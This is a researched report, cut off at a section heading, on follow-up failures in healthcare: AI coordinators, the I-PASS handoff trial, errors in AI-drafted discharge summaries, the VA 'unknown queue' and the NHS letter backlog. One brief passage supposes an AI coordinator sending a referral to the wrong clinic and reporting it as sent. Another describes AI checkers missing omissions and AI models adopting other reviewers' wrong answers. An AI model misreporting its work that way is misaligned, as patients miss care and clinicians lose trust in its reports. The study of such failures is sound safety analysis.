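When an AI coordinator follows up on test results, each doctor may assume that it, as well as the other doctor, is keeping track of them. No study appears to have measured whether doctors follow up on fewer results for this reason, so applying the research on diffusion of responsibility to AI coordinators is an inference.

The effect would depend on what the coordinator does. Suppose again that a doctor working alone acts on 90% of results. The table shows the share of results that receive follow-up if the doctor becomes less attentive and the coordinator ensures follow-up on some of those the doctor misses.

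| Doctor acts on | Coordinator rescues none | Coordinator rescues half | Coordinator rescues 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| 70% | 70% | 85% | 98.5% |

A coordinator that catches 95% of missed results more than makes up for a distracted doctor. The danger is in the column for a coordinator that catches none. A practice might buy a system that only delivers results, believing that it also checks whether anyone has acted on them. If its doctors then paid less attention, nothing would catch the additional results they missed, and patients would bear the full effect.

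People seem to pay less attention when a reliable machine has already checked the work. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half checked boards that a robot had apparently already inspected. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects. Students who followed it found an average of 3.3 of the five it had missed, while those working alone found 4.2 of the same five. The students and the robot together could still find about 98% of all defects, if the students kept the robot's correct marks. The study did not test how far reviewers trust software that writes medical records.

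The closest study of doctors is about diagnosis. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) gave 96 physicians ten written cases and advice from an AI model. They randomly assigned the physicians to four groups, which differed in what they were told about responsibility.

| What the physicians were told | Correct final diagnoses |
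|---|---|
| Nothing about responsibility (control) | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI side share responsibility equally | 49.6% |
| Responsibility prompts appear when the physician and the AI disagree | 71.7% |

The lower accuracy under equal responsibility could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy clearly less well than in the control group. This is consistent with diffusion of responsibility, though Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the physicians felt. Each group had only 24 people, and judging a written case is different from noticing that a result has gone unanswered for three weeks. The study also gives little evidence that telling doctors they are fully responsible is enough to make them more careful.

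Some evidence points the other way. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which people imagined a mistake by a two-member team at a bank. Participants assigned 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, to the human when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another person, even when they imagined being that human. But they were judging a mistake that had already happened, and people who would accept blame for a mistake do not necessarily check more carefully to prevent one.

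Using several AI systems to check one another could create new problems. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, told AI models that other AI reviewers agreed on a wrong answer. With two such reviewers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of tasks fell from 100% to 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not adopt the wrong answer. This is closer to conformity than to the diffusion of responsibility that the paper's title suggests, because the affected models adopted a false answer instead of leaving the work to others.

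Independent providers are more exposed to diffusion of responsibility than the Houston doctors were. Those doctors shared a record, so they could look up whether a colleague had ordered the next scan, which a family doctor and an unconnected lung clinic usually cannot do. An AI coordinator could help by showing each of them what the other has done, especially if it named one owner for each task. But if it wrongly showed that the clinic had dealt with the nodule, the family doctor would have a good reason to stop checking.

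## Handoffs between clinicians, and handoff notes written by AI

A handoff is the transfer of information and responsibility for a patient from one clinician or team to another. It happens at every change of shift and when a hospital sends a patient back to her family doctor. The best evidence on making handoffs safer comes from shift changes, where hospitals reduced errors with a programme that included having the incoming doctor repeat the plan. Independent providers usually send a letter instead of talking, and AI systems have begun to draft these letters.

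### The I-PASS trial

I-PASS is a mnemonic for what one doctor should tell another about each patient. Amy Starmer, a paediatrician in Boston, and her colleagues developed it for doctors in training and published the results of a nine-hospital trial in 2014. It might help because, as *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* points out, the doctor on duty at night looks after more patients, has met few of them and has less supervision.

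The table applies the mnemonic to the lung-nodule example, as if the hospital doctor could speak to the woman's family doctor.

| Letter | Meaning | In the lung-nodule example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Illness severity | She is well enough to go home, but the nodule could be an early cancer. |
| P | Patient summary | She came in after a fall, and a chest scan happened to show the nodule. She takes a blood thinner. |
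| A | Action list | The family practice must refer her to a lung clinic soon. |
| S | Situation awareness and contingency plans | If the clinic has not offered her an appointment by an agreed date, the practice should telephone. |
| S | Synthesis by receiver | The family doctor repeats all this in her own words, and the hospital doctor corrects any mistakes. |

The trial took place on children's wards in the United States and Canada between January 2011 and May 2013. Each hospital counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and then counted errors again in the same months a year later. The hospitals started in three waves.

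The I-PASS mnemonic was only one of the program's seven parts. Trainees also attended a two-hour workshop and a one-hour role-play session, and could work through a computer module. Senior doctors learned to teach the method, then watched handoffs and gave feedback. Each hospital ran a publicity campaign with a logo and posters. Every patient needed both a spoken and a written handoff, and the hospitals built the I-PASS headings into their written templates.

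A research nurse at each hospital searched records, incident reports and the trainees' own error reports five days a week. Two physicians then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the programme. The results cover 10,740 admissions.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | Yes, a 23% fall |
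| Preventable adverse events (harm caused by an error) | 4.7 | 3.3 | Yes, a 30% fall |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 | No |
| Errors in procedures | 1.5 | 1.6 | No |
| Falls | 0.2 | 0.2 | No |
| Infections caught in hospital | 0.3 | 0.3 | No |
| Adverse events that were not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 | No |

This amounts to about one fewer preventable injury for every 70 admissions. Spoken handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, about the same as the 2.4 minutes they took before. Medication errors made up almost half of all errors and barely changed, while the rate of all other errors combined fell by about 39%. Perhaps many medication errors happen when someone prescribes or gives a drug, and a better briefing between doctors would not prevent those errors.

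### Why the receiver repeats the plan

HealthDay's *Better Physician Communication at Shift Change Reduces Errors* describes the last step of a handoff as asking questions and showing that the receiver has understood. This step is a form of verification because the sender can compare what they hear back with what they meant. If the receiver thinks that Thursday's scan is on Tuesday, the sender can catch the mistake while both doctors are still in the room. Asking "Any questions?" is a weaker test because someone who has misheard the day has no reason to ask about it.

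Repeating the plan also settles who will act. A doctor who says "I'll refer her tomorrow" has accepted the task in front of the person handing it over. The dual alerts in Houston did not involve this kind of exchange.

Having the receiving doctor repeat the case back gives less protection against something the sender forgot. If the hospital doctor never mentions a nodule, the family doctor cannot repeat it. The hospital doctor might notice the gap on hearing the case retold, but only if they knew about the nodule.

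### How strong the evidence is

The trial had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as usual during the same months, so other changes could have contributed to the fall in errors. The staggered start makes a single outside cause less likely. The steady rate of unpreventable adverse events does too, because it should also have fallen if the wards had admitted healthier children. Still, the researchers accepted that the design could not prove the programme caused the improvement.

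The nurses who collected the incidents knew whether the programme had started. After it started, recorded errors in taking a history or examining the patient fell from 43 to none. Better handoffs might have prevented some of these errors, but a fall to zero suggests that staff may also have recorded or classified them differently.

Written and spoken handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. At one hospital the error rate rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Better handoffs may therefore not be enough to reduce errors everywhere. The hospitals also introduced all seven parts together, so nobody can tell how much each part, such as repeating the plan or having a senior doctor watch, contributed to the benefit.

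Starmer, Spector and O'Toole (2023), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, later extended the programme to 32 hospitals, including community hospitals and adult wards, and again compared results before and after its introduction. The share of spoken handoffs in which the receiver summarised the case rose from 31% to 83%. Major handoff-related harms fell from 1.7 to 0.9 per trainee per year, and minor harms from 17.5 to 9.3.

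The evidence for those falls of 47% is weaker than the evidence for the first trial's smaller fall of 30%. They come from trainees' reports at the end of a rotation, and the response rate was 58.6%, according to ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022). Trainees who had just learned a new method may also have been less inclined to blame a handoff for harm.

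Adherence is also a practical problem. In *I-PASS reduces harm and improves communication*, Christopher Landrigan, who worked on the first trial, says adherence was 50% at best in that trial and about 70% in the later study. But improvements can last. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic handoffs and found that eight of nine quality measures were still better after 18 months. Readmissions did not change significantly, but they have many causes besides poor handoffs.

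### When a letter replaces the conversation

The doctors in these studies worked in the same hospital, so they could talk face to face, and the incoming doctor could check on the patient if something seemed wrong. When a patient goes home, the hospital instead writes a discharge summary, which the family doctor may read days later. The family doctor often doesn't reply, so the hospital may never learn that the summary was unclear.

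Hospital discharge summaries had problems long before AI wrote any of them. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* describes more than fifteen years of research showing that they were often incomplete, late or missing a workable plan for next steps. Lack of time is one reason. Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, cite a survey in which 44% of hospital physicians said they were too busy to write good ones. They add that hospital physicians and family doctors disagree about how much detail a summary needs.

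A recent count from the Netherlands suggests that discharge letters are still often delayed. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) found finalised letters by physicians for only 300 of the 1,065 patients who left a university hospital in Groningen in one week of April 2025. Some of the other letters may have been finalised later.

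Clinicians may read only part of a letter, even when it is complete. Those who are short of time may focus on the brief hospital course, which recounts the patient's stay, according to *A dataset and benchmark for hospital course summarization* (2024). This section also takes physicians the most effort to write, and many of the new AI tools draft it.

### An early test of AI handoff notes

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can condense dozens of clinical notes into a few paragraphs. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of a small model, Llama 2, adapted to write handoff notes from a New York emergency department to the wards. Three emergency physicians each rated the AI's note and a physician's note for the same 50 patients.

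The AI notes scored 4.06 out of 5 for safety, compared with 4.50 for the physicians' notes. In 13 ratings (8.7%), the reviewer judged that missing information in the AI note could pose a significant safety risk, and in 11 (7.3%) that faulty logic could. No physician's note received either judgement. None of the AI's errors seemed life-threatening, and the few invented details posed little or no risk.

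Llama 2 is long out of date, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems. A finding about measurement is more relevant today. Automated scores, which reward overlap with a reference text or the source notes, favoured the AI notes, but the physicians who read both preferred the notes their colleagues had written. These physicians were not independent reviewers, since they had also helped to prepare the training data.

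### Omissions and inventions in newer studies

Williams and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between AI and physicians. They had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarize 100 hospital stays of three to six days in San Francisco. Hospital physicians then checked each AI summary and the physician's original against the full notes, without being told which was which.

| Average errors per summary | AI | Physician |
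|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Inventions | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |

The AI made about twice as many omissions as the physicians but did not invent more information. Some of what was counted as invented by physicians may have been true, because they could include things they knew but had not written down. Reviewers rated the average error as equally harmful whoever made it. On a scale from 0 to 7, they rated the overall risk of the AI summaries at 0.84 and the physicians' at 0.36, both low scores. Eleven errors could have caused permanent harm, six by the AI and five by physicians, and ten were omissions.

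Other studies have found the same imbalance, though most did not compare the AI with physicians. Stanford tested a tool on a 24-bed hospital unit for ten weeks in 2025, and the physicians in charge gave feedback on 100 of its drafts (Stanford University, *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*, 2026). In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on AI summaries of patients' records. In *OmitEHR* (2026), Lin, Welch and colleagues built software that looks for omissions in AI summaries and asked two physicians to check what it found.

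| Study | AI summaries reviewed | Omissions | Inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University | 100 | In 25% of summaries | In 2% of summaries |
| *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* | 147 | 46 comments | 5 comments |
| Mehri and colleagues | 292 | 20 summaries badly incomplete | None noticed |
| Lin and colleagues | 25 | 5.6 per summary | Not counted |

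The last figure is far higher than the 1.75 from San Francisco, partly because the software pointed the physicians to ten possible omissions per patient, and each counted if one physician agreed. Another reason may be that reviewers who search a long record unaided miss a lot. Lin and colleagues did not test physicians' summaries in the same way, and those might also have had many omissions.

Inventions were more common in an evaluation cited by Lin and colleagues, where 42% of emergency department summaries written by GPT-4 contained invented information and 47% contained omissions. The more recent tests used GPT-4o in Groningen and Gemini 2.5 Pro at Stanford. Both models now have successors, so current error rates may be lower.

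### What editing changes

Most of these figures describe unedited drafts, but hospitals generally expect a physician to correct a draft before it goes out. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, gave trainee physicians in New York ten minutes to read a patient's record, then three minutes to edit each of two summaries, one written by AI and one by a physician. Senior physicians judged the edited AI summaries more complete than the edited physician-written ones, but found more invented details in them.

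This reverses the pattern in San Francisco. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, also found that physicians wrote more complete notes with an AI draft than alone. In the 50 cases studied, the AI-assisted notes were more correct as well, and the median writing time fell from 69.5 seconds to 32.

AI need not make discharge letters worse, and it could improve them if a physician with access to the record checks the draft. It is less certain how carefully physicians will check once the tool is routine. In the Stanford pilot, physicians used 219 of 384 drafts, with edits. They thought the tool saved more than ten minutes per summary, but computer logs showed a saving of three minutes at most.

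### Why a well-written letter can hide an omission

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. If the letter lists the wrong medicine, the patient or the pharmacist may object. To find an omission, Lin and colleagues explain, someone has to go through the patient's record, decide what matters and check whether the summary includes it. A family doctor outside the hospital often cannot open that record.

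The reviewers in Groningen were similarly limited because they saw the letters without the full record. They rated the AI and physician letters equally correct and reported no made-up information, but they had little means of checking either point. They did notice that some AI letters were badly incomplete, most often missing the course of the illness or the management plan. But they had an advantage over a family doctor, who would not have a second letter about the same patient to compare.

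Good writing can make readers less likely to suspect that a summary has left something out. In San Francisco, reviewers found the AI summaries more coherent and concise than the physicians' but less comprehensive. The length of a letter also becomes less informative. In Groningen, the physicians' letters ran from 40 to 966 words, while the AI's ran from 68 to 176. A very long letter can be a sign of a complicated stay, and a hasty one may prompt a phone call. Letters that are all short and polished provide neither cue, although no study here measured whether family doctors call less often as a result.

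One draft from the Stanford pilot correctly described a patient's switch from intravenous antibiotics to tablets, but left out that the patient had already finished the nine-day treatment and that the tablets were to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A doctor who had never met the patient would probably assume the tablets were the rest of the treatment. The patient's physician rated the draft as likely to cause moderate harm, but independent reviewers later concluded that it posed no risk.

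AI summaries can also include plausible but false details. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary of a simulated record attributed an increase in diabetes medication to worsening control of the disease. The reviewer discovered from the full record that the dose was increased because the patient had tolerated the lower one. An AI tool in London invented a diagnosis of diabetes.

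Using another AI system to check the letter does not easily solve the problem. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, removed, added or changed one fact in each of a set of medical consultation notes. They then gave AI checkers both the note and the consultation transcript. A score of 0.5 meant a checker told the flawed note from the original no better than chance. The checkers scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or changed facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

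The checker performed better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. Physicians may do better. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

An AI coordinator that receives a discharge letter has less to work with than these checkers, because it may have no access to the hospital's notes. If the letter leaves out the lung nodule, the coordinator has no reason to create a referral, and its list of unfinished tasks will look clear. Acknowledging receipt of the letter would not reveal the omission. The coordinator could restate the letter to the hospital, much as the receiver does in I-PASS, but an accurate restatement would reveal the omission only if someone who knew about the scan read it.

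## Orders lost by the US veterans' record system

In October 2020, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) began using a new electronic record system at one of its hospitals, in Spokane, Washington. Over the next eight months, the system failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders for scans, appointments and other care. The clinicians who placed the orders saw a normal confirmation. The orders had gone to a list called the "unknown queue", which the hospital's staff did not know existed.

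The fullest account is *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), an investigation by the VA Office of Inspector General. The report's error counts can't be used to estimate how often an AI coordinator would go wrong, because the software followed fixed rules and did not use AI, and the people sending and receiving the orders worked for one organisation. But few other silent failures have such a detailed public record.

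### How an order disappeared

Cerner, the company that built the system, had to match each type of order to the locations that could carry it out. An order went missing when this matching was incomplete:

1. A clinician entered an order, such as a follow-up visit, and chose a location from a menu.
2. The menu listed every location at the hospital, including those that Cerner had not matched to that type of order.
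3. If the clinician chose an unmatched location, the system gave no warning. It accepted the signature and showed the order as placed.
4. The order went to the unknown queue, and the clinic that should have booked the visit received nothing.

Staff could not open the queue, so a Cerner employee had to send them a daily list of the orders in it. Staff then cancelled each order and re-entered it with a matched location. One VA leader compared the system to a post office that stuffs "undeliverable mail behind a bush" instead of returning it.

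Between October 2020 and June 2021, the queue received 8,531 radiology orders and 2,512 others, including follow-up appointments, heart tracings and referrals. The inspectors did not report how many orders clinicians placed in total, so these figures do not give a failure rate to compare with the referral losses described earlier.

The doctors had received confirmation that their orders went through, so they were less likely to notice the failure than if they had heard nothing. The clinics had no reason to expect the patients, so only the patients might have wondered why nobody had called.

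### Who noticed, and how long the repairs took

Four days after the launch, some patients asked about scans that nobody had scheduled, and a radiology technician opened a support ticket with Cerner. The next day, Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 lost orders. They dated from the changeover, when staff had to retype radiology orders from the old system into the new one.

Orders continued to enter the queue after it was found. Cerner counted an average of 1,221 Spokane orders in it at any given time in December 2020.

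| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2020 | The system goes live in Spokane. |
| 28 October 2020 | A technician opens the first ticket about lost orders. |
| May 2021 | VA sends a patient safety team, which goes on to rank the queue among the three most serious of 60 concerns. |
| June 2021 | VA starts checking patients for harm. A VA leader suggests removing unmatched locations from the menu. |
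| September 2021 | Cerner finishes removing them. |
| February 2022 | The system starts to warn clinicians who choose an unmatched location. |
| March 2022 | VA staff can list the queued orders without Cerner's help. |

Clinicians got no warning until more than 15 months after the first ticket. During that time, staff repaired individual orders while the menu kept producing more that needed repair.

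### Harm to patients

VA clinicians reviewed 1,286 of the queued orders, which 273 different clinicians had placed, and identified 149 adverse events.

| Level of harm | VA's definition | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Permanent loss of function or disfigurement, or a need for surgery or inpatient care | 2 |
| Moderate | A longer hospital stay or a higher level of care | 52 |
| Minor | No injury, longer stay or higher level of care | 95 |

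One of the two major cases involved a homeless veteran in his sixties with a history of depression, who had recently screened positive for suicide risk. His psychiatrist restarted his antidepressants and ordered a follow-up visit in four weeks. The order went to the queue, and nobody booked the visit. Six weeks after the first appointment, he called a crisis line from a park, with a razor and a plan to kill himself. Emergency services took him to a hospital, which admitted him. The follow-up visit might not have prevented the crisis, but the psychiatrist would have seen him two weeks before it.

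VA classed almost two-thirds of the 149 events as "minor", which by its definition means they caused no injury. That label may be too mild for some of them. In one "minor" case, an order for treatment and education for a patient with uncontrolled diabetes went to the queue in March 2021. The patient waited 14 months for the appointment, and shortly before it a doctor diagnosed kidney disease caused by the diabetes. The delay may not have caused the kidney disease, but it is hard to be confident that it did no damage.

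About 12% of the reviewed orders led to an adverse event. The review covered only part of the queue, so the rate may differ for the rest. The inspectors also relied on VA's data without independently verifying them.

### Refusing an order or accepting it

The department's older record system handled the same mistake differently. An expert on that system told the VA Office of Inspector General that an invalid order triggers an alert and that the clinician cannot sign it. The clinician, who knows what the patient needs, therefore learns of the problem while the record is still open.

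Once an order is accepted, the problem passes to someone who knows less about it. A manager at the Spokane hospital said staff had to open the patient's chart to judge how urgent a queued order was. Clinicians spent over 400 hours on the first round of the harm review, and a physician spent almost 56 more on a second. The hospital's staff then needed an estimated 597 hours to complete the work.

Refusal cannot catch every error. An order for the wrong clinic will go through if that clinic accepts such orders, and a location can close after the clinician has signed. A queue for undeliverable orders is a sensible backstop, provided staff know about it and check it. When a VA leader asked hospital managers in the region, they firmly opposed eliminating the queue. Now that they knew how to use it, they thought it made patients safer. The inspectors called this a false choice, because VA could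 keep the queue and still do more to prevent orders from reaching it.

Checking the queue does not take much staff time. The Spokane hospital spent 165 hours on it between November 2021 and early May 2022, a little under an hour a day. At that rate, all 171 VA medical centres would need about 56,000 hours a year, or the work of about 27 full-time employees, though this is a rough estimate because hospitals differ in size. The greater risk is that a busy hospital will stop checking a queue that is usually short.

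### The dispute over blame

Donald Remy, then VA's deputy secretary, accepted the inspectors' recommendations but disputed much of their account. He wrote that orders went unfulfilled mainly because of human error, such as mistakes in data entry. He described the queue as a deliberate failsafe and its neglect as a process failure shared by VA and Cerner, not a failure of technology. The inspectors blamed the design, which offered clinicians invalid choices and then indicated that the order had succeeded.

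Both descriptions fit the same event. The clinician chose the wrong location, but had no way to tell which ones were wrong. Training could have helped only if it covered which locations to avoid, and removing those locations from the menu was easier.

Remy also objected to counting the radiology orders. He argued that clinicians had created them by mistake for walk-in patients, so they were not truly unfulfilled. Excluding them would cut the total from about 11,000 to 2,512. The inspectors replied that staff still had to deal with each one. Remy's explanation also cannot account for all of them, because the first lost orders found included scans that patients were waiting for.

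He attributed the other 2,512 to a six-week period in which staff did not work on the backlog and Cerner did not remind them. That explanation does not fit the inspectors' case histories. One patient's order for a compression-stocking fitting entered the queue in December 2020, and the patient still had no stockings in late May 2021, when they went to urgent care with worsening leg swelling.

The two sides also disagreed about whether VA had known of the queue before the launch. Case (2022) told Congress in *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case* that Cerner had produced a document stating that a VA leader approved the queue in January 2020. That leader and the leader's supervisor both said they had not known about it. A Cerner vice president, whom the company had put forward as its expert on the queue, knew of no one who had told VA. Other Cerner customers had been discussing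 problems with the queue on a user forum since 2014.

Oracle bought Cerner in June 2022, a month before the inspectors published their findings. In *Statement of Mike Sicilia*, Oracle's executive vice president, Sicilia (2022), told senators that the queue was "not a bug". He said the orders were awaiting manual review, which staff had not completed in time, and were not lost. He conceded that the process was designed to account for human error rather than to mitigate it.

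VA officials disagreed on how to describe the problem at a July 2022 hearing, transcribed in *Examining the Status of VA's Electronic Health Record Modernization Program* (Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs, 2023). Gerard Cox, VA's head of patient safety, agreed that the queue had harmed patients and said he would not call the fix permanent. Terry Adirim, who ran the record programme, said the queue was a feature and not "something really to be fixed", and blamed poor communication and training. When the chairman asked who had oversight if staff missed problems in the pharmacy part of the system, Cox named the pharmacy office but said that "ultimately it is all of us working together" who must take responsibility.

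At the launch, the queue met the definition of an accountability gap. VA had the duty to care for the patients but could not see their orders in the queue, while Cerner could see the orders but considered reviewing them VA's job. An AI coordinator's developer could end up in Cerner's position if it logged failed messages and assumed that the practice was reading the log.

### 28 orders or 522

VA officials met the inspectors on 23 June 2022 to discuss a draft of the findings. The programme's executive director said that work on the queue was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average. The inspectors had run their own report that morning and found 522 orders across six medical centres.

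Nextgov's *Routing Gap in VA Health Software Led to Patient Harm, Watchdog Says* (2022) described an even wider gap, between the inspectors' figure and the five orders Remy reported for the same day in his reply. But Remy was writing only about Spokane, and he gave its average for May as 28, so both sides may have counted correctly. Spokane was still a poor guide to the other hospitals, because it had the most experience with the queue and had received the most help.

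Neither figure shows how long the orders had been waiting, which matters as much as how many there were.

### The recommendations and the rollout since

The VA Office of Inspector General asked VA to review why Cerner had not told users about the queue, since clinicians had started work without knowing it existed. The office closed that recommendation in September 2022 as not implemented. It also asked VA to evaluate the queue and the measures for managing it, and closed that recommendation in February 2023 as implemented.

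In September 2022, Sicilia told another Senate committee that Oracle had delivered two more alerts, one to message clinicians when an order could not be scheduled and one to warn them when they closed the patient's chart. VA still had to test them. Later that month, VA's health chief said he was "not confident" that the problems were completely solved, according to Federal News Network's *VA ‘not confident’ EHR issues preventing future rollouts are resolved*.

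VA paused most launches of the system in April 2023 because of concerns about usability and patient safety. Nextgov's *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge* (2026) reported that by January 2026, as VA prepared to resume launches, it had still not fully implemented 32 of the inspector general's recommendations on the record programme.

The system then went live at 13 medical centres within six months, and VA plans 26 more launches in 2027. These figures come from *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, November 2026 testimony by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. VA officials told the auditors that four Michigan sites were generally meeting their performance targets, but a user satisfaction survey was unfinished. An association of VA physicians and dentists wants another pause, with independent patient safety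 reviews and repairs at existing sites before any more launches, according to Graham (2026), in *VA physicians’ and dentists’ association urges pause in new health record system*.

GAO also found that, as of August 2026, VA had not fully addressed ten priority recommendations, including some on its handling of support tickets. The unknown queue was discovered through a support ticket, so slow responses to tickets could let a similar fault last longer.

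### If an AI coordinator cannot match a referral

If the family practice in the lung-nodule example asks for a clinic that has changed its name, software like Cerner's would find no match and set the referral aside. An AI coordinator might work out the new name and send the referral correctly, which would avoid some of the failures seen in Spokane. But it might instead choose a different clinic with a similar name and report the referral as sent.

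A wrong guess could be harder to recover from than an unmatched order. Once staff in Spokane knew about the queue, they had a list of the missing orders. A misdirected referral would not be on any such list, and to find it, someone would have to compare what the practice sent with what the right clinic received. The developer can reduce this risk by having the coordinator stop and ask the practice when it is unsure, but this works only if the coordinator detects its own uncertainty.

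Independent providers would also lack a common inspector with the access that VA's inspectors had. Those inspectors could question both the hospital's staff and the department's leaders, and could count the queue in the record system themselves. If a family practice and an unconnected lung clinic shared an AI coordinator, and its developer reported that only 28 referrals were waiting, neither provider could run a report on the whole system to check.

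## Undelivered letters and missed screening invitations in England

NHS Shared Business Services (NHS SBS), an outside company, had contracts in three parts of England to forward letters that hospitals had sent to the wrong family practice. Between 2011 and 2016 it left about 709,000 items unprocessed, and neither the hospitals nor the practices could see the backlog.

In 2018, ministers announced a second failure, saying that a computer algorithm had stopped hundreds of thousands of women from getting their final invitation to breast screening. An independent review found that the software had mostly followed its rules, but that the responsible public bodies had no shared understanding of what those rules should be.

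Neither case involved AI, but in both an intermediary between providers went wrong for years before anyone outside it noticed.

### How the letters piled up

When a patient changes family doctor, a hospital may keep writing to the old practice. Until 2015, the old practice passed these letters to a local support office, whose staff looked up each patient and posted the letter to the right practice. NHS SBS, a joint venture between the Department of Health and the private company Sopra Steria, took on this work in North East London, the East Midlands and the South West. The letters included test results, changes to medicines and child protection notes.

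The company signed contracts with 26 primary care trusts, which at the time paid for local health services. According to the 2017 *Investigation* by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending auditor, 21 of the 26 contracts explicitly required redirection, but none set a performance measure for it. Other tasks, such as registering patients and paying practices, had targets for speed and accuracy. The company earned about £193,000 a year from redirection, out of £12 million for all its support services to family practices.

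NHS SBS estimated that it redirected 700,000 items a year, but it kept no log of them, so nobody could compare the number arriving with the number leaving. Staff had no written instructions until December 2014. To protect patients' privacy, managers told some staff to read only enough of a letter to find the right address. A clerk who followed that rule might not know whether a letter contained an urgent test result or a routine form.

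### Who knew about the backlog

| Date | Unprocessed items | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| January 2011 | 8,146 | NHS SBS, which had inherited them |
| January 2014 | About 205,000 | Senior managers in the unit that handled the letters |
| June 2015 | 351,500 in the East Midlands alone | An administrator, who warned a senior manager |
| March 2016 | 435,000 | The chief executive, then NHS England and the Department of Health |
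| February 2017 | 709,000 | The public, since July 2016 |

The January 2014 figure came from an internal review that also warned of the risk to patients, but the managers made no plan to deal with it. The files sat in a room labelled "clinical notes" until a general manager removed the label because "you don't want to advertise what's in that room". NHS SBS told the National Audit Office that leaving the door unlabelled helped keep the records secure.

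In the summer of 2015, an administrator tried to report the problem to the Caldicott Guardian, the person responsible for protecting patients' data, but the post was vacant. He then sent three emails to the head of medical records and the corporate governance team. In August he added that colleagues had started to destroy some of the documents.

The head of medical records investigated and concluded that staff had destroyed 35 sacks of records in line with policy. It is unclear whether the sacks contained any of the undelivered letters. John Neilson, the company's chief executive, later told MPs that the manager who investigated the complaint was among those involved in the delay (Public Accounts Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2017). The company disciplined six managers, including that one, and four of the six had left by the time he testified.

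In September 2015, NHS SBS recorded the backlog in a risk register as a £45,000 cost, without mentioning harm to patients. In December, the chief financial officer overheard managers discussing the boxes and told them to report the matter. A form completed in January wrongly stated that no clinical data were at risk. NHS SBS told NHS England, its customer, on 16 March 2016. Neilson explained to his board that the team had considered the work "just filing".

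### Who did the repair work

NHS SBS proposed to hire 45 people and clear the backlog in six weeks, but it took until December to return all the letters. When NHS England checked the envelopes the company had prepared for each practice, it found letters for other practices inside and had to sort the low-priority mail again.

Family doctors had to do much of the clinical work, comparing each letter with the patient's record and judging whether the delay might have caused harm. NHS England paid 7,330 practices a total of £2.5 million for this, an average of about £340 each. According to a ministerial answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, practices with fewer than 20 items received a fixed payment of £50.

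Practices had already been paid to review the letters, but in May 2017 they had still not reported on 175,000 lower-priority items. NHS England later said it would reclaim about £260,000 from practices that it claimed had not reviewed their letters, according to Pulse Today, a magazine for family doctors.

NHS England put the administrative cost at at least £6.6 million, about 34 years of NHS SBS's income from redirecting mail. By June 2017, NHS SBS had spent £2.26 million on fixing the problem but had not contributed to NHS England's costs, and the two were still negotiating. The Department of Health also had a financial reason to be careful about blaming the company. Its officials noted in April 2016 that doing so publicly could void the company's insurance, leaving the company or the department to pay.

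### Whether patients came to harm

By 31 May 2017, reviewers had found 1,788 cases of potential harm, in which a doctor thought the delay might have mattered or the patient had since died. Of these patients, 333 had died, but the reviewers had no evidence linking any of the deaths to the backlog.

NHS England then took a more cautious view of which cases needed clinical review and raised the number to 5,562. Its chief executive, Simon Stevens, told the Public Accounts Committee in October 2017 that reviewers had cleared 3,624 of them and that there was still no evidence of harm. In June 2018, the committee reported two cases in which expert consultants could not rule out harm, with almost 2,000 others still under assessment.

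Confirmed harm therefore appears to have been rare, although the count was unfinished. Most of the letters were probably routine, and some patients may have got the care they needed by asking for it. NHS SBS could not have known this when it left the letters in boxes.

### A second backlog that no contract covered

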